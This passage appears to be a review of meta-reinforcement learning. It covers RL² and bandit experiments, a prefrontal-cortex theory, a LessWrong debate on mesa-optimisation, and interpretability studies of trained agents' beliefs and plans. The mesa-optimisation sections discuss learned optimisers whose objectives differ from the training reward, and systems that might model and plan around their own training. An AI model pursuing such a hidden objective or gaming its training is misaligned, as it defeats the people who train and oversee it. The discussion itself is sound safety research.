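Experiments with small random environments showed the same pattern. Each environment had 10 states and 5 actions, and each attempt lasted 10 steps. Over lifetimes of 10 attempts, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, and the best hand-designed method earned 150.2. Over 100 attempts, RL² earned 1,913.7, while an optimistic form of posterior sampling earned 1,973.9. Ten attempts give the agent only 100 steps, too few to learn all 50 combinations of state and action well. The researchers think RL² did better on short lifetimes because it had learned to stop exploring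 sooner.

The researchers trained their maze agent with two attempts at each maze, then tested it with five. In small mazes, the average length of its successful attempts fell to 39.1 steps on the second attempt, then rose to 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 on the next three. The agent kept most of its gain but didn't improve further. In larger mazes, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8 and then rose to 169.3. Sometimes the agent found the target on the first attempt and searched for it again on the second. These figures come from the best of several training runs, which varied a lot. The results suggest that the agent learned a somewhat unreliable procedure suited to two attempts in a small maze.

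### Learning the structure of a family of tasks

Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a regular structure that a network could learn to exploit. In one experiment the agent had five pulls across 11 arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant that the second arm paid 5.

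Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any other arm, but the agent can then pull the best arm four times, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until one gives a reward of 5 earns 11 on average. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the best one. Thompson sampling searched among the ordinary arms, and UCB tried every arm once. This is clearer evidence of learned exploration than the ordinary bandits provide, because the agent gave up a larger immediate reward for information. However, the eleventh arm had the same meaning in every training task, so the agent didn't have to discover that meaning during the test.

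In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish model-free learning, in which an agent repeats actions that have led to reward, from model-based learning, in which it uses knowledge of what each action leads to. In this version, one action leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, and the other action does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which state is rewarded more often changes at random from one lifetime to the next.

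Suppose that at the start of a lifetime the agent takes the action that usually leads to B, but lands in A and receives a reward. A is now 90% likely to be the better state, and the other action reaches it more often, so switching gives a 66% chance of reward on the next round, compared with 34% for repeating. A simple model-free learner would repeat the action because it was rewarded. The trained network switched, even though the outer loop had used a model-free algorithm.

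The network could produce this result without planning ahead. Wang and colleagues suspected that it had instead learned to represent which state was currently better and to link each possibility to an action. The transition probabilities were the same in every lifetime, so the outer loop could build them into the weights. The network's memory only had to hold which state was better.

The psychologist Harry Harlow had tested monkeys on a similar problem in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. After several rounds, Harlow replaced both objects. With enough practice on different pairs, the monkeys needed only one round with a new pair to know which object to choose. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. They trained agents on 1,000 photographs and tested them on another 1,000 with the weights frozen.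 From the second round on, a successful agent always chose the rewarded photograph, even if its first guess had been wrong.

Because the test photographs were new, the agent could not have memorised which ones earned a reward. But it had already learned that one of the two would be rewarded every time, so it only had to find out which one. Training was unreliable. With the best settings, 43% of runs reached top performance, compared with 26% for a simpler network.

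### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) proposed that the brain works in a similar way. On the standard account, the neurotransmitter dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received, and this signal gradually changes the connections between neurons. In their theory, this slow process is the outer loop. The inner loop consists of changes in the activity of a recurrent network formed by the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the regions connected to it. These changes can adapt behaviour before the connections have time to change.

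They supported the theory with six sets of simulations. One was based on a game in which the chances of reward were stable in some periods and changed rapidly in others. People learn faster from recent results when the chances are changing, and so did the simulated network with its weights frozen. Another was based on an experiment in which monkeys chose between two targets, only one of which gave a reward at any time. When a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had tried that target again. Direct associations between targets and past rewards cannot easily explain this, but the simulated network reproduced it because it had learned that the two targets always swap roles.

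The simulations show that the theory can account for findings of this kind, but they aren't direct evidence that the brain uses the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues looked for qualitative matches rather than fitting the data closely, and in most simulations they treated the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. In their simulation of Harlow's experiment, the learning curve averages only the 14 of 50 networks that reached top performance. The theory does make testable predictions, for example that disrupting dopamine while an animal first learns the two-step task should interfere with the development of model-based behaviour. The theory also depends on the standard account of dopamine, and Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, notes that researchers have challenged the simple version of that account.

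### When does exploration appear without a bonus?

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms encourage exploration directly, by making some actions random or adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked when an agent trained only to maximise reward would explore anyway. They proposed that this requires a task that recurs often enough for information to be useful again, an agent with a memory of earlier attempts, and training that gives early actions credit for later reward.

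They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action. The model played three-armed bandits and a grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. They then changed one condition at a time. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best actions scores 1. Memory is measured in tokens, the units in which the model receives its record of actions, observations and rewards.

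| Condition | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attempts per lifetime on average, 1,024 tokens of memory | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 attempts per lifetime on average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 attempt per lifetime on average | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| No credit for reward on later attempts | about the same | 0.41 |

The agent needs recurring tasks and enough memory to do well. These scores measure reward rather than exploration, so an agent that forgets what it finds will score badly even if it looked for information. The grid task requires more memory than the bandit task because each attempt takes many steps instead of a single pull.

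Surprisingly, the bandit agent did about as well without credit for later attempts. Rentschler and Roberts hypothesize that the model's value estimates vary with irrelevant details of its context, so that it behaves roughly as if it were using Thompson sampling. A simpler explanation may be that some bandits need little deliberate exploration beyond what comes from maximizing the next reward. In the example with two arms and two pulls, an agent that maximizes only the next pull's reward also switches after a loss, because the untried arm now has the higher expected reward. In the grid, where a useful discovery can take many steps, credit for later attempts raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

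Training may also include help with exploration even when there is no bonus. Rentschler and Roberts trained on records of random actions, so their model didn't have to find informative actions by itself. Wang and colleagues rewarded randomness during training and, in the bandit experiments, gradually reduced that reward to zero. An outer loop can reinforce a useful search strategy only if the agent sometimes tries it, which may rarely happen when rewards are scarce. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses this problem by adding an exploration bonus during training, calculated partly from the agent's belief about its task.

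## Is this learning, or only a policy that reacts to what it has seen?

An agent that stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss is using its experience, even though its weights are frozen. In 2020, members of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety, argued over whether such behaviour reveals anything about the network's internal workings.

Adam Scholl began the argument with his notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, a co-author of the prefrontal-cortex paper who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind at the time. Botvinick said that his group started with one learning algorithm and a second emerged by itself. According to Scholl's notes, this requires only a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of related tasks. If conditions this general are enough, the same thing should happen in many other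 systems, which alarmed Scholl.

### What is a mesa-optimiser?

Scholl's worry came from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities for ones that score well on an explicit objective function. A training algorithm, which they call the base optimiser, fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that earn more reward.

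A trained network can be an optimiser, but it need not be. *Notes on Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives the example of a network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks one that leads to a particular result. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that searches for or selects actions according to its own objective. Mesa-optimisers worry safety researchers because that objective may differ from the reward used in training.

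Scholl thought the meta-trained networks were a fairly clear example of mesa-optimisation, because one algorithm had trained a network that then raised its own reward by what looked like another algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues had cited RL² and DeepMind's work as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, at first took the networks' improvement after their weights were frozen as evidence that mesa-optimisation was likely and hard to avoid, but he became less sure after reading the objections.

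### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic reinforcement-learning theory predicts the result. In a bandit task, the best policy has to keep track of past rewards, because the agent cannot see which arm is better. Training tends to find policies close to the best, so training on bandits should produce a network that tracks past rewards, and nobody should change their mind when it does. Shah compared this to an agent that plays the video game Pong and looks at where the ball is before moving the paddle, since both agents act on what they have observed.

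Shah didn't object to the word "learning", and he agreed that the learning happens in the network's activity rather than its weights. He objected to treating it as evidence of a search inside the network. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the network contains a search and $B$ the behaviour that the researchers saw. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid B)}{P(\text{not } S \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid S)}{P(B \mid \text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}.$$

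Suppose someone is 30% confident in $S$, and thinks the behaviour has a 95% chance of appearing if there is a search and a 90% chance if there isn't. Seeing the behaviour should raise their confidence only to 31%. Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was not evidence about the internal structure of the networks.

Psychologists face the same limit in rational analysis. As Binz and colleagues describe it, the researcher specifies an agent's goal and environment, derives the Bayes-optimal solution and tests it against data. A good match helps explain why the agent behaves as it does, but many mechanisms could produce the match.

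Scholl answered that several of the DeepMind researchers had experience in machine learning and had still presented their finding as new. Shah conceded that this counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to experts. Theory also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, and most of Wang and colleagues' runs on the Harlow task fell short of top performance. The experiments therefore showed that training could find such policies in practice, which the theory had left open.

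### Does the network do more than repeat what worked?

Nevan Wichers pointed out that a simple rule might explain the behaviour in the image task. The agent could choose at random 10% of the time and otherwise choose the image that had brought the most reward over the last ten steps. It would then explore, remember and improve without comparing plans.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied that researchers in the field usually claim more than this. They say the network's activity tracks the sufficient statistics of the task, such as the number of wins and losses on each arm, and so approximates Bayesian inference. A rule that repeats the winning arm would need only one neuron to record that arm, and it would earn less reward.

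The two kinds of agent can behave differently after a loss. Suppose each arm's chance of winning is drawn uniformly, as in the earlier example, and one arm has won eight times and then lost once. An agent that always switches after a loss will leave it. An agent that keeps counts will estimate the arm's chance of winning at 9/11, or about 0.82, compared with 0.5 for an untried arm, so with only a few pulls left it should stay with the first arm.

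Branwen's reply deals with the simplest rules, but keeping counts isn't search either. In a game of ten pulls on two arms, the agent can face only 715 combinations of wins and losses when it has to choose. A table could hold the Bayes-optimal choice for each. An agent that looked up its choices in the table would behave exactly like one that worked out the consequences of each pull beforehand.

Scholl offered two cases that sounded more like search. One was the two-step task, but Wang and colleagues suspected that their network had solved it without planning ahead. The other was Duan and colleagues' maze agent, because Scholl found it hard to imagine how it could find targets quickly without searching for them. The agent does search the maze by moving through it, but an agent that just follows the left-hand wall also does this, without ever comparing two routes.

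### Why would training produce a second learning procedure?

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, asked in a follow-up post why training would build a learning procedure into the network when a sophisticated one was already running outside it. Hubinger answered that the training algorithm can use an action's result only after the agent has acted, so if acting well within an attempt requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself.

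One commenter objected that a training algorithm can update the weights after every step, so the timing of updates can't be the whole explanation. They thought it more likely that weight updates are a poor way to track evidence, because each update makes a small local change, while a network's activity can move directly to the state that represents the new totals.

Branwen attributed the advantage to specialisation, because an algorithm that has to solve fewer problems can solve them more efficiently. His example was OpenAI's robot hand. The algorithm that trained the hand's network could also train an agent to play the strategy game Dota 2. The trained network would be no use at Dota 2, but it adapts to a new version of the hand with far less experience than the training algorithm would need. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes earlier work in similar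 terms, with outer optimisers that need a lot of data producing inner optimisers that need little.

Specialisation can explain why the inner loop is fast, whether or not the network contains a search. Fast adaptation is therefore weak evidence of a general learning procedure, because the speed may come from assumptions that hold only in the training tasks, as with the rule that fails on the alternating slot machine. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen describes a fast but possibly misguided inner process constrained by a slow outer one. That constraint ends once the weights are frozen.

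### Search and control

Demski thought that part of the confusion came from using "optimisation" for two different things, which he had separated in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process compares possibilities and chooses one. A route planner, for example, compares several roads before the driver sets off, and can discard a bad route before anyone drives it. A control process, such as a thermostat or a missile guidance system, acts on the world at every moment and cannot take a choice back. A controller need not represent its objective, so an observer may have to infer the objective from its behaviour.

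Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control, and Demski did not want to adopt that restriction. A bandit agent is at least a controller, because each pull moves it towards more reward. We cannot tell from its behaviour whether it also compares possible pulls internally.

Demski saw some reason to think internal search was more dangerous than control, because a system that searches could model the world, including its own training, and plan accordingly. But he didn't think controllers were safe, because a controller that runs a reinforcement-learning procedure can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour nobody anticipated. Another commenter doubted the distinction would hold in practice, since a network might approximate a search quite well using parts that only do control.

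Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, also came to put less weight on how the optimisation works. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he recommends an account of mesa-optimisation partly because it plays this down.

### From forecasting rain to learning

Demski also described a series of imaginary climates to show that ordinary prediction turns gradually into something like learning. In the simplest climate, rain always lasts two days. A network trained on it predicts a second rainy day after the first, and nobody would say that the network had learned to learn.

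In the next climate, rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, and sun today makes sun tomorrow more likely. After seeing one rainy day, the frozen network predicts a rainy spell better, which looks like learning from a single example. If each further day of rain makes the next rainy day more likely still, the network's predictions during a rainy spell keep improving as it sees more rain.

In the last climate, the rules change over time. For a while sun and rain alternate, then long spells become more likely to end, then a pattern such as rain, rain, sun keeps repeating. To predict the weather well, the network has to infer which rules currently apply, and its model begins to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm.

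Throughout the series, the network estimates tomorrow's weather from the weather so far. Demski saw no need to assume that it contained a separate agent or even a separate algorithm. But he thought that, at some level of complexity, learning a general way of adapting might be easier than learning every special case, and that this might count as mesa-optimisation.

Demski called the more limited ability to recognise a familiar task "task location", another name for task identification. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which could do sums when its prompt included a few worked examples. The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that the model probably wasn't learning arithmetic from those examples, and was more likely using them to recognise that the task was arithmetic.

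A small calculation shows how much task location can look like learning. Suppose that training contains two equally common climates. In one, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. A network that knows both climates, but not which one it is in, starts by giving a repeat a probability of 0.5. After seeing one repeat it should raise this to

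$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

and after two in a row to 0.89. Its predictions improve with experience, yet all it has found out is which of two familiar climates it is in.

In a climate where rain, rain, sun repeats forever, changes outnumber repeats by two to one, so the same network acts as if it were in the second climate and predicts a change every day. It is right two days in three, however many days of weather it is given. A general learning procedure would learn the three-day cycle and stop making mistakes.

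Real cases can be much harder to classify. Demski asked whether a language model that writes a parody of Harry Potter after a brief demonstration is learning a task or locating one. Its training data include much relevant text, but perhaps never that combination. He said he had no idea which description fitted the reinforcement-learning experiments, and he revised his post to say that they were only a small amount of evidence for mesa-optimisation. He still thought the distinction mattered for safety, because training data tightly constrain what a network can do if it only locates tasks, but less so if it learns new ones.

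GPT-3 also raised doubts about treating reinforcement learning as a special case. It was trained to predict text, without rewards, and had no hidden state to carry forward from one word to the next. Demski asked why improvement with frozen weights should suggest an inner optimiser in one kind of system and not the other. Branwen argued that the lack of a hidden state made no real difference, because a large enough network that can reread the whole history can reconstruct whatever a hidden state would have stored.

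### Is almost every task a distribution of tasks?

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, extends Scholl's side of the argument to ordinary reinforcement learning. It lists four conditions for an inner learning procedure to emerge: the agent's observations must carry information about reward and about its past actions, it must have a memory, and it must train on a distribution of tasks. Most games and robot simulations meet the first two conditions without a special reward input, because the agent can see whether its actions bring it closer to a valuable state. An agent without internal memory can sometimes use its environment as memory.

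Conjecture argues that the last condition is also easy to meet. Learning to solve one particular maze already involves a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random position, if its hidden state starts with random values, or if it chooses some actions at random and so reaches the same corridor by different paths. Conjecture admits that this is somewhat pedantic.

However, a distribution of tasks doesn't always give the agent anything to work out. If an agent can see the whole maze and its own position, it has nothing to discover even if its starting point is random, and a policy without memory can do as well as any other. Training rewards adaptation only when different tasks require different actions and the agent can't tell at once which task it is in. Many realistic environments meet both conditions, but this has to be shown for each one.

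Conjecture doesn't consider adaptation dangerous in itself. It is more concerned with planning, and it gives a mathematical reason to expect planning in larger meta-trained agents. Let $\psi$ stand for the hidden facts that define the current task. Drawing on work by Ortega and colleagues from 2019, Conjecture says that training pushes the agent's policy towards

$$P(a \mid \text{history}) = \int P(a \mid \psi, \text{history})\, P(\psi \mid \text{history})\, d\psi.$$

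The first term inside the integral is the probability that action $a$ is the best one if the task is $\psi$, and the second is the probability of that task given what the agent has observed. An agent could approximate the integral by considering a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each, and weighting the results by how likely each task is, which would look a lot like planning.

But the formula describes posterior sampling rather than Bayes-optimal behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with eleven arms, an agent that already knew the task would never pull the arm that only gave information. The formula therefore assigns zero probability to pulling that arm, yet the trained agent pulled it first.

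The equation for the Bayes-optimal value of a bandit looks even more like planning, because it includes the best action after every possible result. Conjecture's comparison therefore still holds after the correction. But the comparison is with the problem's solution, which a network can produce in other ways, as the table with 715 entries does. Conjecture accepts that an agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole calculation at once, and says its reasons for expecting planning are weak.

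### Which part of the disagreement is factual?

Scholl and Shah agreed that the networks improve through changes in activity while their weights are frozen. Much of their remaining disagreement depended on what "search" means. Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", who saw search almost everywhere. Shah replied that if the word is used so broadly, any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and no experiment can make this more or less likely. On the narrower definition, a network has to compare possibilities against an explicit objective, and the experiments did not show whether these networks do.

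That leaves two separate factual questions: whether an agent can learn new tasks, and whether it compares plans. An agent could learn many kinds of new tasks without comparing plans, or plan carefully in the one game it knows and never adapt to another.

Researchers can test how far the adaptation reaches by comparing scores across attempts, as in the maze example, on tasks with regularities that were absent from training. They also need to know how well an agent could do by treating the new task as the most similar familiar one. In the three-day climate, that agent is right two-thirds of the time, so only a score that rises clearly above two-thirds would indicate more general adaptation. Researchers could check that the gain depends on experience by wiping the agent's memory between attempts.

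Search is harder to test for from an agent's behaviour alone. Extra computing time before each action should often help an agent that searches and not help one that looks up its answers, but an improvement wouldn't prove that the agent searches, because it might use the time to refine an estimate. Researchers could get more direct evidence by looking inside the network. If the agent compares plans, they should be able to find predicted outcomes for actions it considers and rejects. Changing one of those predictions, without changing the agent's observations, should then change what it does.

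## What has been found inside trained agents?

An agent's choices reveal little about how it makes them, so some researchers have examined the networks directly. They have mostly used tasks with a known best solution, where they can check Gwern Branwen's claim in the LessWrong discussion that a meta-trained network's activity tracks the sufficient statistics of its task.

### Does the network keep count?

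*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on 14 small tasks. Ten were prediction tasks. In one, a program picks a coin with a random bias, and the network predicts the probability of heads before each flip. Others replaced the coin with a choice among three symbols, or with numbers drawn from bell-shaped or exponential distributions. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits. Every lifetime lasted 20 steps.

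The researchers compared predictions by giving both agents the same observations and measuring how much their probabilities differed. For bandits, they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. By the end of training, the differences were negligible, and separate training runs had converged on the same behaviour.

They then compared the agents' memories. Both agents can be written as a machine with a state $s$, which changes with every input $x$ and determines the output $y$:

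$$s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1}).$$

The network's state is its hidden state. The ideal agent's state is a short list of numbers, such as the count of wins and losses on each arm. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some translation $\varphi$ turns every state of $N$ into a state of $M$ such that

$$\varphi(g_N(x,s)) = g_M(x, \varphi(s)) \quad \text{and} \quad f_N(x,s) = f_M(x, \varphi(s)).$$

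In other words, translating a state before or after updating it gives the same result, and both machines give the same output. Mikulik and colleagues looked for approximate translations by training a second, smaller network to translate the states. They then measured the errors in the translated states and in the outputs on new lifetimes.

The translation worked well in one direction. From the network's hidden state, the researchers could recover the ideal agent's counts, and the ideal agent then gave nearly the same output as the network. Translating the counts into a hidden state often produced the wrong output. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores more than it needs. After heads, tails, heads, the ideal agent is in the same state as after tails, heads, heads, but the network may be in two different states, and the counts are the same for both. Translating only the main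 components of the hidden state and setting the rest to their average values may also have added to the errors.

Recovering the counts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in the bandit tasks the researchers could often recover them about as well from an untrained network. A large recurrent network with random weights still reacts differently to different inputs, so its state works as a scrambled record of its past inputs, from which the translating network can compute the counts itself. The stronger evidence is that the trained network also acts on the information as the ideal agent would.

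### A good policy with an untidy memory

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two-way test to a wider range of tasks. One was the Tiger task, in which the agent chooses between two doors. One door hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, and what it hears is correct 80% of the time in the easier version and 70% in the harder one.

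The ideal agent needs to remember only the probability that the tiger is on the left. At 80% accuracy, hearing it on the left twice gives

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.94.$$

Hearing left, right, left, left gives the same probability as hearing left, left, because one "right" cancels one "left". An RL² agent could store the two histories differently and still make the same choice after both. Training on reward alone does not penalise the difference.

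Kuo and colleagues compared standard RL² with a version that trains its memory to predict. The memory produces a probability distribution $q_t$ over a few hidden variables $m_t$, which serves as the agent's belief. Training raises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(o_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}).$$

The first two terms favour accurate predictions of the next observation and the next reward. The last is a small penalty for changing the belief, which discourages the network from storing details that don't help it predict. A separate network chooses actions from the belief, and only that network learns from reward.

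Standard RL² earned close to the maximum reward on most tasks, including ordinary bandits, bandits whose arms changed during the lifetime, and the easier Tiger tasks, but its hidden states failed the two-way test. Standard RL² agents can therefore behave almost optimally without forming the compact belief that a Bayes-optimal agent would use. With prediction training, the layer that held the belief came much closer to the ideal. The layer's small size cannot explain the difference, because standard RL² had a layer of the same size in the same place.

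The agent with prediction training also earned more in two cases. One was the hardest Tiger task, with 70% accuracy and a tiger that has a 10% chance of changing sides at each step. The other was a version of Wang and colleagues' bandit with 11 arms, one of which reveals the best arm. Standard RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use what it revealed. Wang and colleagues' agent had solved its version, but Kuo and colleagues say that agent received the clue in a more structured form, whereas their own agents had to infer it from the size of the payout.

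There is less evidence that a tidier belief helps an agent generalise. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the hardest Tiger task, where observations were 70% accurate, and tested them at 80%. The predictive agent averaged −15.9 and standard RL² −25.6. But standard RL² had already done worse on the training task, so it may have been worse at the task overall rather than worse at generalising. In another test, the predictive agent learned faster after a change in which arms could be the best, but it did so by updating its weights, not by adapting in memory.

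### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Mikulik and colleagues' results show that training can find the best policy for the training distribution, at least when the tasks are small. As the alternating slot machine showed, such a policy can be a poor one elsewhere. In one of their prediction tasks, the coins land heads only one time in six on average. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal prediction for these coins is

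$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{1 + h}{6 + h + t}.$$

After ten heads in a row, the ideal agent gives another head a probability of 0.69. If every bias had been equally likely in training, the probability would be 0.92. The agent will therefore be slow to adapt to a two-headed coin, even though its predictions are optimal given its training.

A network might also depart from the ideal agent on histories that were rare in training. With these coins, only about one lifetime in 3,000 begins with ten heads. Mikulik and colleagues drew their test histories from the training tasks, so such cases barely affect their averages. They also found that networks trained on lifetimes of 20 steps still behaved well in lifetimes of 30 steps.

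Both problems appear in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*. In this paper, Neil Rabinowitz of DeepMind compared an ordinary network, which learns a task by changing its weights, with a meta-trained one, which learns it by updating its hidden state.

He used three kinds of task. In linear regression, the network predicts outputs that depend strongly on some patterns in the inputs and weakly on others. In nonlinear regression, it learns a curve made of five waves of different frequencies. In the bandit task, the input identifies one of five situations, each with a different best action. The table shows how much longer the network took to learn the harder part of each task than the easier part.

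| Harder part compared with easier part | Learning in the weights | Learning in memory |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern with 1/50 of the strength | 9 times as long | 1.05 times |
| The highest frequency and the lowest | 6.4 times | 1.5 times |
| The last situation learned and the first | about 400 times | 4.3 times |

The ordinary network learns a task piece by piece, while the meta-trained one learns nearly all of it at once, as a Bayes-optimal agent would. The difference is largest in the bandit because an ordinary network that has found the right action for one situation starts to favour it in the others and stops trying alternatives. The meta-trained network has learned from its training tasks that the situations are unrelated.

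Halfway through a lifetime, a meta-trained network is more likely to have a rough version of everything than to have the main regularities right and the details wrong, which is the pattern someone used to ordinary training might expect. Rabinowitz points out that people who teach or oversee such systems could misjudge which mistakes to expect.

Rabinowitz also tested networks outside their training distribution. A network trained only on the three highest frequencies did not learn the lower ones at all. The Bayes-optimal agent for that training distribution would fail in the same way, because it assigns zero probability to any curve that contains lower frequencies.

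In linear regression, the networks increasingly underestimated patterns stronger than about 95% of those in training. The ideal agent would have measured them accurately after a few examples, because it treats strong patterns as unlikely but not impossible and the data contained so little noise. The networks therefore stopped behaving like the ideal agent at the edge of their training distribution. Training on stronger patterns moved this limit but did not remove it.

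### Recognising the task

In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) proposed that an RL² agent's hidden state acts as a belief about which task the agent is in. To test this, they trained a second agent whose memory they wiped after every attempt. From the second attempt onwards, they gave it the task's identity. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, the task's identity must be what the RL² agent carries from one attempt to the next.

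The experiments used two environments, each with two tasks. In one, the agent had ten pulls on a pair of arms, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other nothing. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then stayed with the winning arm, earning an average total of 9.5. In the other environment, the goal was at one of the two ends of a corridor. Both agents searched for it on the first attempt and walked straight to it on the second.

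This is weak evidence about the hidden state, which Alver and Precup did not examine directly. With only two tasks, an agent needs to remember only which one it is in, so any two agents that play well will behave alike. An agent that remembered only that the left arm gave the reward would also have passed the test.

The proposal offers an explanation for some failures. Alver and Precup cite an experiment in which an RL² agent learned to make a simulated ant walk forwards and then could not make it walk backwards. If the agent only tracks which familiar task it is in, walking backwards isn't among the possibilities. They also note that RL² does badly when rewards are rare, which makes sense if the agent relies on rewards to identify its task.

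### Reasoning about causes

Some tasks have too many variants for an agent to meet them all in training. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent agents on randomly generated systems of five variables. Each variable could raise, lower or leave unchanged each later one, which gives 59,049 possible systems. The researchers kept 408 for testing and ensured that none was a relabelled copy of a training system.

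One variable was always invisible to the agent. In each lifetime, the agent had four steps to gather information. In the main version, it could set any visible variable to 5 and see what happened to the others. The program then set one variable to −5, and the agent chose a variable and received its value as a reward. Choosing at random earned −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable the program had set earned about 0.

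To do better, the agent has to separate causes from correlations. Suppose that raising $A$ lowers $B$ by the same amount, and that both also vary randomly by a similar small amount. If the agent merely observed $B$ at −5, it should infer that $A$ is probably about 2.5. But if the program has forced $B$ to −5, the agent can infer nothing about $A$ from it, and $A$ is still close to 0. In that case, an agent that relies on correlations would overestimate the reward for choosing $A$.

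In one experiment, the agents could only observe variables, not change them. They still earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations, but only when the variable that the program set had a cause within the system, which is when causal and correlational reasoning give different answers. When a hidden variable affected several others, agents that could intervene did better than agents that could only observe. Across all the test systems together, their advantage was small enough to be chance ($p = 0.06$).

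The researchers also asked what would have happened on the previous step if the program had set a different variable. To answer, the agent has to work out the random variation on that step and apply it to the imagined case. The trained agents did this well enough to choose correctly between variables that would otherwise have tied. In all the experiments, agents that chose what to test or observe did better than agents that gathered information at random.

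Because the test systems were new and the weights frozen, the agents could not have relied on stored answers. They had learned a procedure for investigating a system of this kind. But every test system had the same number of variables, the same possible effect strengths and the same four investigation steps as the training systems. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the agents learned formal causal reasoning, but their evidence comes from the agents' choices, which learned shortcuts for five-variable systems might also produce.

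### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have found more direct evidence of planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained recurrent agents by model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves. The agents' networks store a set of numbers for each square of the board and do several rounds of computation before each move. The agents played well and improved when they had extra time to compute, which suggests search but doesn't prove it.

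*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in the hidden state of such an agent. The researchers trained linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were much more accurate than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do.

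When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network started on a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the predicted routes came to match its later moves more closely.

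They then edited the plans. Each probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible prediction $k$, such as "never" or "push right". If $g_{x,y}$ is the part of the hidden state for the square at $(x,y)$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of a similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent for each of the network's three layers.

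| Layer | Agent's route, edited | Agent's route, random | Box's route, edited | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

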